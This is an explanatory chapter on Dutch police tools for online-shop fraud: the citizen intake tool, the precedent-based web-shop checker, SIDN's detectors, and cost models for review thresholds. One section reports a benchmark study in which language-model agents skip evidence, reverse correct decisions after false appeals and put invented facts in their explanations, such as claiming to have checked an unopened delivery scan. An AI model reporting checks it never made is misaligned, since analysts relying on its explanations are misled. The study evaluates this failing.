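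The tool can ask about 15 facts, each of which may be true, false or still unknown, which makes more than 14 million combinations. Some are impossible, since a person who ordered nothing can't have received fake proof of delivery, and excluding these leaves about 5.4 million. The tool has to work out whether any of the missing facts could still change its advice. If none could, the advice is stable and the tool stops asking questions. A missing fact is relevant if learning it could help settle the advice, and the tool asks about the relevant fact with the highest priority.

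Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, describe a citizen who has waited three months for an order but has not mentioned payment. The tool therefore asks whether she paid. If she did not, she cannot count as a victim under the rule in their example, whatever else she adds, so the tool can stop. If she did, it next asks about the web shop.

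After the last question, the tool advises the citizen what to do and gives a reason if it advises against filing a complaint. People had used it more than 300,000 times by the time of Odekerken's thesis.

The developers first tried to train a model to predict the right advice directly from the complaint. The results were unsatisfactory, partly because the model did not account for information missing from the complaint and could not provide good explanations for its advice. The developers also lacked reliable old cases for training, because busy analysts had often not asked all the relevant questions.

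### The rule and how its conditions can fail

Odekerken and colleagues give a simplified version of one of the rules, under which a citizen who paid, received nothing, waited long enough and was not dealing with a trusted web shop is usually a victim of online trade fraud. The rule is not certain because an honest sale can meet all four conditions, and fraud can also occur when any of them is not met.

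| Condition | How an honest sale can meet it | How a fraudulent sale can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer paid | A real shop took the money and is late | The buyer became suspicious and kept his money |
| Nothing came | The courier lost the parcel | The seller sent a box of scrap paper |
| The buyer waited long enough | A shortage or strike outlasted the wait | The seller promised delivery in three months |
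| The shop is not on the trusted list | The shop is new and nobody has checked it | An analyst listed the shop by mistake |

The police require a complainant to have waited at least five days after the promised delivery date. This looks like the easiest condition to automate because software can count the days, but the seller chooses the promised date. A fraudster who promises delivery in twelve weeks can keep his victims from meeting this condition for three months, by which time he may have closed the shop.

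The police decided to accept complaints about attempted fraud as well, in which the buyer noticed the fraud in time and did not pay. The developers then had to ask whether such a buyer must also wait five days. Odekerken reports that this was hard to answer. It was a question of police policy, and people had to settle it before the software could apply a rule.

The trusted list also depends on the buyer naming the right shop. The director of Thuiswinkel.org, the Dutch online retailers' association, told a newspaper that more rogue sites were abusing the names and logos of well-known shops. A victim may believe he bought from the real shop and say so in his complaint. Example rules in the 2025 paper therefore treat a web address that resembles a popular shop's as evidence of deception, but the tool can apply them only if it has the address.

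A diagram in the thesis adds a condition missing from the simplified rule. Payment and non-delivery support a finding of fraud only if there was also a deceptive trick, such as a fake track-and-trace code. This is closer to Article 326, but the citizen may not know whether the code is fake. A code that never shows movement could come from a fraudster or from a real shop that printed a label but failed to send the parcel.

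The tool cannot test whether the citizen is telling the truth. Odekerken and colleagues explain that it treats the citizen's observations as certain, so no argument can attack them. If a buyer falsely claims that his coffee machine never arrived, the claim supports an argument for fraud just as a true one would. The same happens if he is honest but doesn't know that his neighbour took the parcel in. To discover either, an analyst would have to look for evidence outside the complaint, such as the courier's delivery record.

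### What happens when the trusted list is wrong

Police analysts check suspicious web shops and can add those they judge honest to the trusted list that the intake tool uses. Wrongly listing a shop can therefore affect every later complaint about it.

Suppose a shop delivers its first fifty orders on time to build a reputation. An analyst investigates after an early complaint, finds nothing wrong and lists the shop as trusted. The shop then stops delivering and keeps taking money.

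The man with the missing coffee machine now uses the tool. He paid, waited three weeks and received nothing, but the fourth condition fails because the shop is on the list of trusted shops. Under the simplified rule, no further answer can produce an argument for fraud, so the tool does not ask whether the seller sent him a fake tracking code. It advises him not to file a complaint. Odekerken's sample explanation for such a case is that it is "probably not a case of fraud" because the shop is trusted.

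An early experiment she cites found that substantive reasons of this kind can improve citizens' trust in the tool. Greater trust is useful when the advice is right, but here it would make the man more likely to accept a mistake.

If he follows the advice, the police never receive his report. Suppose the shop cheats 60 people who use the tool and 40 of them don't file a report. Analysts then see 20 complaints instead of 60. In Odekerken's examples, analysts consider the number of complaints, among other things, when they judge a shop, so the mistaken listing reduces the evidence that could correct it. This is the selective-labels problem again, but here the tool's own advice helps cause the missing data.

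The police could recheck a listed shop whenever, say, ten people have received the "trusted shop" advice about it, whether or not those people then filed a report. The police might first have to change how they use the data. According to the Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, the government's public description of the tool, they use the data only for the report itself.

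### Advice that citizens can ignore

As an important safeguard, citizens can always ignore the tool's advice and file a report, and the police process every report regardless of the tool's verdict, according to the Algorithm Register entry last updated in November 2025. A "reject" verdict therefore only advises the citizen against filing. In the terms used earlier, a person is in the loop for every complaint that reaches the police.

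The safeguard works less well for people who take the advice. Many victims already doubt that reporting is worthwhile, so it may take very little to discourage them. NL Times cites official statistics showing that victims of online shopping fraud were less likely to go to the police in 2023 than in 2021, mostly because they saw no point. One participant in the help desk's pilot had also thought filing a report would be useless.

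Odekerken's thesis reports that the tool's advice matches the analyst's decision in around 85% of submitted complaints, but it gives no figure for how often the advice matches what really happened. Analysts typically decide independently of the advice, so the agreement is not just a result of analysts copying the tool. But both could be wrong about the same shop, particularly if they rely on the same statement from the buyer.

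The 85% figure also leaves out complaints that citizens abandoned after the tool advised against filing, where wrong advice would do the most harm. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how often analysts accept complaints. If they accepted 85% of those submitted, a tool that told everyone to file would agree with them just as often.

Some disagreements between the tool and analysts arise because analysts decide later. By then, the police may have investigated the shop because of earlier complaints and found it fraudulent. The tool's advice may still have been reasonable given the facts available at the time.

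A true accuracy figure would be hard to produce, because the police rarely find out who was behind a sale. In 2024 they identified a suspect in almost 8% of online shopping fraud cases, up from less than 2% a few years earlier. A random audit could still improve on the agreement figure. Analysts could check a sample of complaints with the seller and the courier, including some abandoned complaints where the citizen had agreed to be contacted.

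The thesis contains mathematical proofs about whether the tool draws the right conclusions from its rules and facts, and the Algorithm Register entry refers readers to them. The proofs can't establish that the buyer answered truthfully or that a shop belongs on the trusted list.

### How much a second fact can add

The tool uses arguments, not probabilities, but a calculation can show how weak non-delivery is as evidence of fraud. The numbers in this example are invented.

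Suppose 1,000 people complain soon after their parcels were due, and 40% of them are dealing with a fraudster. Three weeks later, the parcel still hasn't arrived in 95% of the fraudulent cases and 60% of the honest ones. That leaves 380 fraudulent cases and 360 honest ones, so waiting three weeks has raised the probability of fraud only from 40% to about 51% (380 out of 740).

An analyst now tries to contact each seller. Suppose 80% of fraudulent sellers cannot be reached, compared with 10% of honest ones. Among the cases with no parcel, 304 fraudulent sellers and 36 honest ones are unreachable, so the probability of fraud in this group is about 89%.

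| Invented example of 1,000 complaints | Fraudulent | Honest | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Nothing after three weeks | 380 | 360 | 51% |
| Nothing came, and the seller is unreachable | 304 | 36 | 89% |
| Nothing came, but the seller answers | 76 | 324 | 19% |

The phone call is more informative than the missing parcel because fraudsters are eight times as likely as honest traders to be unreachable, but only about 1.6 times as likely to have a missing parcel. Among the complaints, the odds of fraud start at 400 to 600, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.58 for the missing parcel gives 1.06, and multiplying that by 8 for the unreachable seller gives 8.4, or an 89% probability of fraud.

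This multiplication is valid only if the two signs are independent within each group. Among honest sellers, for example, those who failed to deliver must be no harder to reach than those who delivered. That is doubtful, because a bankrupt shop neither sends parcels nor answers the phone. If 40% of the honest sellers who failed to deliver were unreachable, they would number 144 instead of 36, and the probability of fraud would be about 68%.

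Even if 89% of unreachable sellers are fraudulent, about one in nine is honest. Being unreachable could justify a closer investigation, but the police would need more evidence before taking a shop offline.

A complaint may not show whether the seller can still be reached. The buyer may not have tried to call, or may have written to an old email address. Software can ask the buyer about this and tell an analyst that the answer matters, but somebody has to contact the seller. Without that information, a software verdict after three weeks of non-delivery would be little better than a coin toss.

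### Whether AI agents look for the missing evidence

An agency might hope a language-model agent could do some of this searching. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, tested eight models on cases where the first impression often points to the wrong decision. They used 115 of the 750 tasks in their benchmark. In the shopping tasks, an agent works in the back office of a simulated web shop and decides on refunds and suspected fraud. It has to open order histories, logs and staff notes itself to find the evidence it needs.

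In one group of tasks, buyers falsely claim that an item never arrived, and the agent has to compare the claim with the courier's delivery scan. Decision accuracy on these tasks averaged 22.5%, compared with 41.2% for all the shopping tasks. The agents visited only 17.5% of the pages they needed to check.

The 22.5% average comes from eight models attempting only five tasks each, and is equivalent to nine correct decisions out of 40. If all eight models had got one more task right, the average would have risen by 20 percentage points. The scoring also gives partial credit for some cautious alternatives, such as passing a case to a person instead of denying a refund. Ordinary complaints may be easier than tasks designed to mislead, and models newer than those tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, may do better.

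The wider results are more informative about why the agents failed. When the researchers gave them stronger hints about where to look, the share of necessary pages they visited in the shopping tasks rose by 16 percentage points on average, and decision accuracy rose by 11.4. The agents could find evidence that they had not looked for on their own. A police force could therefore give an agent a fixed list of records to retrieve, such as the delivery scan and the buyer's earlier claims, and leave the decision to an analyst.

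Dishonest buyers may also contest decisions against them. Sakib and colleagues used a subset of the shopping tasks and a set of online moderation tasks to send agents a false but plausible appeal after the agents had decided correctly. The GPT model reversed 60% of its correct decisions and the Gemini model 52%. When a model had decided wrongly and received genuine evidence, it almost never fully corrected the decision.

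In 12.6% of all runs, the agent's explanation contained invented facts. An agent could report that a delivery scan confirmed the buyer's story without having opened the scan. An analyst who reads only the explanation could not tell that this had happened, so the agency should log the pages the agent opened and show the log beside the explanation.

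## How the Dutch police web-shop checker keeps analysts in control

The police learn from a complaint what happened to one buyer. To find out whether the shop is fraudulent, analysts at the police's national internet fraud desk, the LMIO, have to examine the shop itself. Some of this work is routine, such as checking whether a company number exists. The rest is investigation, such as phoning the seller or testing how the shop takes payment. *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) proposed a tool that does many of the routine checks, suggests a verdict and shows the analyst which further checks could change it.

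No legal rule defines a fraudulent web shop. Odekerken explains in her thesis that analysts judge a suspicious shop by comparing it with shops they have already judged. The tool makes the same kind of comparison and gives one of three labels as advice: honest, fraudulent or undecided.

### What follows from a verdict

If analysts judge a shop honest, they can add it to the trusted list in the intake tool, but wrongly listing a shop can discourage later victims from reporting it. If analysts judge a shop fraudulent, the police ask the companies that keep it online to disable it.

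In late November 2024 SIDN, the .nl registry, began a one-year pilot in which it disables any shop the LMIO identifies as fraudulent, without investigating further. Before that, according to SIDN (2024), it could act only if the owner had broken its terms, for example by giving false registration data. SIDN would ask the owner to verify the data and could disable the shop if it had received no satisfactory answer after three days. A fraudster who had registered the shop in a real person's name could pass this check.

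The pilot closes that loophole. Speed matters because a fake shop finds new victims every hour. But an honest owner also loses the three days to respond, so the police have to catch their own mistakes. The LMIO requires a second team member to review every case before it requests a takedown. This review helps less if both people rely on the same mistaken advice from the software.

### Three reasons against a trained classifier

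Odekerken and Bex object to building a web-shop checker the usual way, by training a classifier on shops that people have labelled honest or fraudulent. They argue that fraudsters change their methods, that an analyst has to check every verdict, and that the police need reasons they can pass on to others.

Their example of fraudsters adapting comes from SIDN's research group, which noticed in 2017 that domain names once used by dental practices and bakeries now hosted shops selling discount shoes. The new shops had long page titles full of brand names, so the group built BrandCounter, a detector that compared the words in each title with a list of more than 1,100 terms. Moura and Wabeke report in *Detecting and Taking Down Fraudulent Webshops at the .nl ccTLD* that 12,000 domain names had more than five matches. SIDN notified the companies that had registered the names, and the number of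 suspicious shops fell steeply.

After August 2018 BrandCounter became much less effective. The group wondered whether the fake shops had disappeared or their owners had learned to avoid detection. It then built a second detector, FaDe, and found hundreds of fake shops that BrandCounter could not detect because their owners no longer put brand names in page titles. *Counterfighting Counterfeit* (2020), the academic paper on this work, reports that the two detectors led to the removal of more than 4,400 shops.

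This example is weaker evidence against trained classifiers than it may seem, because the fraudsters evaded BrandCounter, a hand-written rule. FaDe, a trained classifier, found the shops that BrandCounter missed. It used nine features of a shop's registration and technical infrastructure, which are harder to change than a page title. Odekerken and Bex argue more convincingly that a classifier would need an AI expert to keep updating it, while their tool can take new information directly from analysts.

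FaDe's results also support their second reason, that someone has to check each verdict. In a poster on the project, SIDN Labs (2019) reports a precision of 1.00 on FaDe's test set. When staff at a credit card company checked the shops it flagged among real .nl domain names, precision was 0.73. That may be too high, since Moura and Wabeke write that FaDe flagged 1,407 domain names and the company confirmed 894, which is 64%. The 0.73 and the 64% would agree if the company could judge only about 1,225 of the flagged names, perhaps because some shops had already closed.

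An analyst who checks each verdict may still leave too much to the software and miss its mistakes, which Odekerken and Bex refer to as the "control problem". They therefore want the tool to show where it could be wrong. The analyst also has access to facts that the software lacks, such as which bank account receives a customer's money.

Their third reason is that a verdict has to persuade people outside the police. Analysts already record the factors behind their conclusions, because the police use these factors to warn the public and to support takedown requests. A registrar, the company that registered the domain name, could do little with a fraud score of 0.93 and no explanation.

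The police could still use a trained classifier to find suspicious shops and the checker to help analysts examine them. FaDe searched the whole .nl domain, whereas the checker starts with an address that someone already considers suspicious.

### From a web address to a list of factors

An analyst enters a web shop's address, and a program called a scraper downloads the shop's pages. Other programs then extract features, which are simple observations such as "the site shows a trustmark logo" or "the site gives this VAT number". For some features, the software has to query an outside organisation's database.

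The tool then applies rules to turn features into factors that count for or against the shop's honesty. Using https, which encrypts the connection between shop and customer, is a good factor, and showing the logo of a trustmark organisation the shop does not belong to is a bad one.

Suppose the software finds a trustmark logo on a page, and the trustmark organisation's database has no record of the shop. Together, these findings support an argument that the shop uses a fake trustmark. But the software may have mistaken another image for the logo. If the analyst looks at the page and finds no trustmark, the argument fails, because the rules let an analyst's observation override the software's.

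The tool accepts an argument only if other accepted arguments defeat every objection to it. Under this cautious standard, if two equally strong arguments contradict each other and nothing else resolves the conflict, the tool accepts neither.

### How earlier cases decide a new one

The tool compares the shop's factors with those of shops that analysts have already judged. It uses the philosopher John Horty's model of legal precedent, which is based on *a fortiori* reasoning. For example, if a court convicted someone on certain evidence, it should also convict someone against whom the evidence is at least as strong.

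Under this rule, the tool must label a web shop fraudulent if it has every bad factor of a shop already judged fraudulent and no good factor that the earlier shop lacked. It must label a web shop honest if it has every good factor of a shop already judged honest and no bad factor that the earlier shop lacked. If neither condition holds for any earlier shop, the tool leaves the new shop undecided.

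Let B(x) be the set of shop x's bad factors and G(x) the set of its good factors. If analysts judged an earlier shop p fraudulent, then x must get the same verdict whenever B(p) ⊆ B(x) and G(x) ⊆ G(p).

Suppose the only earlier case is a fraudulent shop with a fake trustmark, a foreign bank account and https. The table compares two new shops with that case.

| Shop | Fake trustmark (bad) | Foreign bank account (bad) | https (good) | Valid VAT number (good) | Verdict |
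|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier case | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fraudulent (analyst's decision) |
| Shop A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fraudulent |
| Shop B | Yes | Not found | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Shop B after a test payment reveals a foreign account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Shop B if its VAT number also proves invalid | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fraudulent |

Shop A has both bad factors and no new good one, so it gets the same outcome as the earlier case. The outcome would not change if analysts also counted a missing VAT number as a bad factor, since that would only strengthen the case against the shop.

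Unlike the earlier shop, shop B has a valid VAT number and no known foreign account. A test payment may reveal a foreign account, but the VAT number would still count in shop B's favor. The analyst who judged the earlier shop never had to decide whether a valid VAT number would have outweighed the evidence against the shop, so her decision does not settle the question for shop B.

The rule does not weight factors. An analyst might think that a fake trustmark matters far more than a VAT number, but the tool cannot take this into account until she decides a case that shows it. If she judges shop B fraudulent despite its VAT number, her decision becomes a new precedent. A valid VAT number then no longer prevents a fraud verdict for the next shop with the same bad factors.

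This makes it easy for a fraudster to avoid an automatic "fraudulent" verdict. He could copy a real company's VAT number, which would add a good factor that the earlier fraudulent shops lacked. The tool would then normally return "undecided", which takes up an analyst's time but does not clear the shop.

Wrongly classifying a shop as honest is the more dangerous error. In Odekerken and Bex's example, a shop seems honest because, like an earlier honest shop, it has an existing Chamber of Commerce number and a valid VAT number. A fraudster who copied both numbers could get the same result. The tool therefore also shows that the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, and that the analyst can check this by making a payment.

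### What the analyst can do

The analyst can read the reasons for the tool's advice, correct a feature, add a factor, and decide cases that the tool leaves open.

The reasons are the shop's factors and a comparable earlier case. If the analyst doubts a factor, she can ask for the argument behind it, including the features the software extracted. For shop A, she might find that the "fake trustmark" was a delivery company's logo.

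The analyst can then correct that feature herself, without a programmer, and the tool recalculates its advice. Without the fake trustmark, shop A no longer has every bad factor of the earlier case, so the advice becomes "undecided".

Analysts can add a factor when the tool has missed something that matters. Suppose an analyst notices that a shop has copied its customer reviews word for word from a competitor, and the tool has no factor for this. She can add one to the case herself immediately. The tool stores such additions, but it can't detect copied reviews automatically until an AI expert uses the examples to write software for that.

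When no earlier case applies, the analyst decides whether the shop is honest or fraudulent and adds it to the collection of precedents. The new decision cannot contradict an earlier one, because the tool leaves a shop undecided only if no precedent forces a verdict.

*Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) lists four options for an analyst who disagrees with a precedent that applies. She can treat the new shop as an exception and keep it out of the case collection, remove the earlier cases that conflict with her decision, correct the facts of those cases, or correct the facts of the new one. She can't store two contradictory decisions, because the tool could then have to classify the same shop as both honest and fraudulent.

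An analyst might disagree with an earlier decision because it was a mistake, or because the meaning of a factor has changed. For example, a foreign bank account might have been rare among honest shops when an analyst decided the earlier case but common a few years later. Setting the new shop aside as an exception is quick, but the outdated precedent would still apply to the next shop.

In her thesis, Odekerken requires an analyst to check every piece of advice the tool gives the police, because a wrong verdict has serious consequences. Under her formal model, the tool could in principle decide without an analyst whenever all the facts are known and a precedent applies. The analyst's control therefore depends on police practice as well as on the mathematics.

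### Choosing the next check

Analysts rarely know everything about a shop, and each check takes time. Odekerken and colleagues use stability and relevance, as in the intake tool, to decide which checks are worth making.

Facts about a web shop fall into three groups. The software can obtain some reliably, such as the number of complaints in the police system. It can get others wrong, such as whether the shop has a terms and conditions page, because it may miss the link. It cannot find out the rest. For example, someone has to start a payment to discover that an advertised safe payment method does not work.

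The advice is stable once no unknown fact could change it. Until then, a check is relevant if its result could belong to a smallest set of findings that would make the advice stable.

Odekerken and colleagues illustrate this with three invented precedents.

| Earlier shop | Trustmark member | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Honest |
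| 2 | No | No | Yes | 5 | Fraudulent |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Fraudulent |

The rule applies to numerical factors as well as yes-or-no ones, so six complaints count against a shop at least as strongly as two.

Suppose a new shop has no trustmark and six complaints. The software has found no terms page but may have missed one, and nobody has tested the payment option. The tool suggests a test payment. If the payment option proves fake, the shop is at least as bad as shop 3, whether or not it has a terms page. The advice is then "fraudulent" and stable, so the analyst does not need to look for the terms page.

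If the payment option works, none of the three precedents can apply, because shops 2 and 3 both had a fake option and shop 1 had a trustmark that the new shop lacks. The advice is then "undecided", which is also stable. A single test payment is therefore enough to determine the tool's advice.

Sometimes one check is not enough. If the VAT number of shop B in the earlier example may be invalid, both the VAT check and the test payment are relevant, because the tool can reach "fraudulent" only if both results count against the shop. An analyst who made only the test payment and saw no change in the advice would still need to check the VAT number.

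Testing every combination of unknown facts could take too long, since six properties with six possible values each can combine in 46,656 ways. To test whether a "fraudulent" verdict is stable, Odekerken and colleagues instead have the software fill in every unknown fact in the way most favourable to the shop. If the precedents still force "fraudulent", no other combination can change the verdict.

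The shortcut is fastest when the tool can rank the possible values of each property from best to worst, which isn't always possible. In an example from Odekerken's thesis, one shop has a few complaints, none withdrawn, and another has many complaints, some withdrawn. Neither record is clearly worse, so the tool has to try more combinations.

In *Justification, Stability and Relevance for Transparent and Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (2022), Odekerken describes the process as a loop. The tool gives its current advice and lists the relevant checks, the analyst reports what she finds, and the tool updates its advice. This continues until the advice is stable or she decides that further checks are not worth the effort. The definition of relevance does not depend on the time or money a check takes or on how likely it is to reveal anything. If a test payment and a quick phone call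 are both relevant, the analyst has to choose between them.

Stable advice can also be a poor reason to stop investigating. Suppose shop B's VAT number is known to be valid. The tool's advice is then "undecided" whatever a test payment reveals, so it no longer lists the payment as relevant. But the analyst still has to decide whether shop B is fraudulent, and she would want to know where its customers' money goes. The tool could help by listing the unknown bad factors whenever it leaves a decision to her, even if none of them could change its advice.

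### Earlier cases with missing facts

The 2023 version of the model allows missing facts in a new case but assumes that precedents are complete. However, an analyst may judge a shop without establishing every fact about it. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024) therefore extends the model to precedents with missing facts. Odekerken's thesis also covers this extension.

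In the extended model, an analyst can store a decision and leave some facts open. The tool then assumes that her verdict holds whatever those facts are. In an example from the thesis, an analyst judges a shop honest because it has a working safe payment option, and leaves open a range for the number of complaints it has received. This tells the tool that the number doesn't matter within that range.

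This is convenient if an analyst leaves a fact open because it is irrelevant. But she may also leave it open because she ran out of time, and the tool would treat both the same way. If she never looked up the complaints, she could unintentionally create a precedent that clears shops with many complaints. The form for storing a case could let analysts mark each open fact as irrelevant or unchecked, and the tool could exclude cases with unchecked facts from the precedents until someone completes them.

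The extension also tests whether an analyst can store a verdict without contradicting an earlier one. Suppose one precedent is an honest shop with few complaints and a working safe payment option, and another is a fraudulent shop with many complaints, some withdrawn, and no safe payment option. The analyst wants to store a verdict on a third shop, which may have few or many complaints and whose advertised payment option may be real or fake.

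If the analyst stored the shop as honest, her verdict would also cover a shop with many complaints and a fake payment option, which is worse than the shop already judged fraudulent. If she stored it as fraudulent, her verdict would also cover a shop with few complaints and a working payment option, which matches the honest one. The model gives her a reason to investigate, because either verdict would go beyond what she knows and she can store neither until she learns more.

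### Where the design can fail

People have to write the rules that turn features into factors. Odekerken and Bex concede that this takes a lot of work, but consider it worthwhile because the rules also produce the explanations. Many rules follow a simple pattern in which a feature counts as present if the software detects it or an analyst sees it, and the analyst's observation overrides the software's result if they conflict. This makes new rules easier to write, but somebody still has to notice and describe a new kind of fraud, because the tool will not suggest a check for a trick that has no factor yet.

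A mistaken precedent can do more harm, because it affects both the verdicts on later shops and the checks the tool suggests. Shop 1 in the table above was judged honest despite a fake payment option and ten complaints. Odekerken and colleagues consider a new shop with a trustmark, a terms page, four complaints and an untested payment option. Because of shop 1, the advice is "honest" and stable, so the tool does not suggest a test payment.

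If the analyst was wrong about shop 1, the mistake would clear the new shop and also steer analysts away from the test that could reveal the mistake. They could correct the precedent, but only if they disagreed with it, which may require a check the tool did not suggest. The number of victims could be large. The LMIO's team leader told SIDN that an estimated one in five victims reports web-shop fraud, so ten complaints could mean about 50 victims.

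Some mistakes also affect many more decisions than others. A hypothetical tool with five good and five bad factors would have 1,024 possible combinations of factors. A fraudulent precedent with two bad factors and one good one determines the outcome for 16 of them, or 1.6%. A fraudulent precedent with one bad factor and four good ones determines the outcome for 256, or 25%, because many more combinations contain evidence of fraud that is at least as strong. Real shops are not spread evenly over the combinations, but in general an analyst who labels a shop fraudulent on thin evidence creates a much broader precedent than one who does so on overwhelming evidence.

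The police could use this to decide which precedents to review. The software could count how many combinations and recent verdicts depend on each precedent, and a second analyst could recheck the precedents with the highest counts. As a random audit, analysts could also fully investigate a few shops with stable advice, including the checks that the tool treats as irrelevant.

Even a well-chosen prompt may not lead the analyst to scrutinize the advice. In Odekerken and Bex's example, the analyst first reads that the shop seems honest and only then that a test payment could change that assessment. If she has thirty more shops to check, she may accept the advice and skip the payment. Experiments on automation bias support this concern. The police could record how often analysts carry out the suggested checks and how often the results change the advice. If analysts skipped most of the checks,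 the prompts would provide little protection.

### A test with three analysts

For a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Taking down malicious webshops*, Ekhart (2022) designed and tested an interface for the tool, by then called the WEbsite Evaluation Tool (WEET). He built a working demonstration and revised it through five rounds of tests with WEET's developers. Three LMIO analysts then used it to evaluate real web shops. The study included a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators go through a task step by step to find where users might get stuck.

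Ekhart concludes that the interface allows fast and accurate decisions if it follows usability guidelines, supports the mental shortcuts people use to make decisions, and applies the 80/20 rule, the idea that a small share of causes accounts for most results. A test with three analysts can reveal a confusing button or a badly placed warning, but it is too small to provide a reliable error rate or represent analysts with different levels of experience and workload.

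Speed may also conflict with the purpose of the prompts. An interface that emphasises a few informative factors helps analysts with ordinary cases, but a careful fraudster will try to get exactly those factors right. To find out whether analysts stay in control, researchers would have to give them some shops with wrong advice and count how often they notice, with and without the suggested checks. In 2022, Odekerken planned a similar study of how analysts perform with the tool and use its suggestions, but her thesis gives no results from such a study in its account of the checker.

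### Whether the police use the tool

The evidence on use is inconsistent. In 2020 Odekerken and Bex wrote that they were still implementing the tool at the police. The library record for Ekhart's thesis describes WEET in January 2022 as a system "used by" the LMIO, and Odekerken also wrote in a 2022 paper that the police already applied it.

In June 2023, Odekerken and colleagues reported that they had implemented a simplified version of their model at a national police force, with more properties than the four in their examples. But in December 2023, in the handbook edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, Odekerken described the web-shop dashboard as "in development", while hundreds of people were using the intake tool every day. In her thesis, which she defended in January 2025, she says that the police have implemented both systems, but gives usage figures only for the intake tool.

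These statements can all be true if analysts were using an early version while the developers kept working on it. SIDN's 2024 article describes how LMIO staff search police records, look at a shop's age, location and prices, and check whether its owner has registered many other domain names. It mentions that they use "a variety of applications" but does not name the checker. The police have built at least a simplified version and tried its interface with analysts, but there is no firm evidence that analysts rely on it in their daily work or that it has made their verdicts more accurate.

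## How to decide which cases software may close

In the Dutch web-shop checker, an analyst confirms every verdict. An agency with 100,000 claims cannot review every one, so it has to decide which claims software may close without review. It can estimate the probability that each claim is fraudulent and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. However, the agency can check those probabilities only by reviewing some of the claims it would otherwise close.

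### The costs of clearing, stopping and reviewing

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Clearing a fraudulent claim loses the agency an amount L, so the expected loss from clearing a claim is pL. Stopping an honest one does harm W, so the expected harm from stopping a claim is (1 − p)W.

A review costs c in staff time. If analysts detect a share d of the frauds they review and wrongly stop a share f of the honest claims, the expected cost of a review is c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fW.

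Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed fraud costs £3,000, a wrongful stop does £2,000 of harm and a review costs £60. Analysts detect 80% of frauds and wrongly stop 5% of honest claims. If a claim has probability p of being fraudulent, the expected cost of reviewing it, including analysts' errors, is £160 + £500p.

| Probability of fraud | Clear | Review | Stop | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
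| 2% | £60 | £170 | £1,960 | Clear |
| 6.4% | £192 | £192 | £1,872 | Clear or review |
| 15% | £450 | £235 | £1,700 | Review |
| 40% | £1,200 | £360 | £1,200 | Review |
| 73.6% | £2,208 | £528 | £528 | Review or stop |
| 90% | £2,700 | £610 | £200 | Stop |

Review is cheapest between about 6.4% and 73.6%. At the lower limit it costs the same as clearing, and at the upper limit the same as stopping:

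- lower limit = (c + fW) / (dL + fW)
- upper limit = ((1 − f)W − c) / ((1 − f)W + (1 − d)L)

The band is wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. If a review cost £900, the limits would meet at 40% and no claim would be worth reviewing.

An agency can estimate L from past overpayments, but W is harder to measure. W includes missed rent, weeks of phone calls and the strain of an accusation, and claimants bear most of it. An agency that counted only its own losses would set W at zero and, under the rule, stop every claim.

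A larger W also makes careful review more important. If a wrongful stop did £10,000 of harm, the review band would run from 19.3% to 93.5%. The lower limit rises because analysts wrongly stop some honest claimants too. If they wrongly stopped only 1% of honest cases, the band would start at 6.4% again.

### Without automatic stops

Many agencies legally cannot stop a claim automatically, for reasons a later section covers. Their software can only clear a claim or send it to an analyst, so analysts review every claim with an estimated fraud probability above 6.4%, even those that are almost certainly fraudulent.

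For a claim with a 90% probability of fraud, an automatic stop has an expected cost of £200, all from harm to honest claimants. Review has an expected cost of £610: £60 in staff time, £540 in missed fraud and £10 in harm to honest claimants. The ban therefore protects honest people at the expense of public funds.

Review may cost less than this suggests, because analysts probably detect more than 80% of fraud when the evidence is strong. If they caught 95%, review would cost £205, almost the same as an automatic stop.

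An agency could hold payment while a claim waits for review. A two-day hold does little harm, but a long queue can make the hold as harmful as stopping payment, as the suspended tax refunds described earlier show.

### When staff cannot review the whole band

An agency with too few analysts should have them review the claims where a review saves the most compared with the best action software could take alone. Which claims those are depends on whether software may stop claims.

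| Probability of fraud | Saving from review if software may stop claims | Saving from review if it may only clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £90 | £90 |
| 25% | £465 | £465 |
| 40% | £840 | £840 |
| 60% | £340 | £1,340 |
| 90% | None (review costs £410 more) | £2,090 |

Suppose an analyst has time to review two of these five claims. If software may stop claims, she should review those at 40% and 25%, because automatically stopping the claims at 60% and 90% has a fairly low expected cost. If software may only clear claims, she should review those at 90% and 60%. The common practice of working down from the highest score therefore suits agencies that cannot stop claims automatically.

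The ranking should also account for the amount at stake and the time a review takes. A case with a 25% chance of losing £20,000 should be reviewed before one with a 60% chance of losing £500. A review that takes two days has to save far more than one that takes 20 minutes to justify the time spent.

If software may stop claims, a shortage of staff narrows the band from both ends. For example, an agency that has time only for reviews that save at least £300 would review claims between 18.4% and 61.6%.

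The agency also has to decide what happens to claims that nobody reviews. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. In the simulation, the payment goes through if no analyst has reviewed it by then.

One study compared a rule with fixed thresholds for alerts and automatic blocks with a rule that sends fewer alerts as the queue grows. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the other. With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unreviewed, compared with 12% of the other rule's, but losses were about equal at 32% and 31%.

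Scheduling mattered as well as headcount. When analysts worked the same total hours but at the times payments arrived, the share of the fixed rule's alerts that expired fell from 52% to 2%.

The percentages will not apply to benefit claims, because a claim does not expire in half an hour. But an unopened alert on a continuing benefit has a similar effect, because the payments continue. An agency that raises its threshold when staff are short at least knows which claims it has decided not to review.

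### Learning to defer

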